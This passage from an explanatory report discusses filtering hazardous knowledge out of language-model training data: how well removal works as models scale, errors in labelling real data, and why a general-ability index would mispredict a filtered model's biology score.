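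Removal could become more or less effective as models get larger. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size than smaller ones did. If that trend continued, removal would be more effective at the frontier. But a larger model can learn more from the few relevant passages that a filter misses and infer more of the missing material from neighbouring subjects. The larger GRAM models were better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and the absolute level matters most for safety.

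Real data is also harder to sort accurately than the data in a controlled experiment. To imitate this, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data. Filtering then left much more of the sensitive knowledge in the model than GRAM did, because the unlabelled documents passed through the filter. Anthropic also raises the possibility that some dangerous skills are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

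General ability and a dangerous skill could remain highly correlated across models even if a developer completely removed the skill from one of them. Suppose that general ability and hazardous biology correlate at 0.90 across 100 models with ordinary training. A developer then releases another model with average general ability and, because of filtering, a biology score three standard deviations below average. Adding this model lowers the correlation only to 0.86. An index of general ability would still predict an average biology score for the filtered model, an error about seven times the typical error for the other models.

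The figures would be the same if the developer had instead used specialised training to raise the biology score three standard deviations above average.
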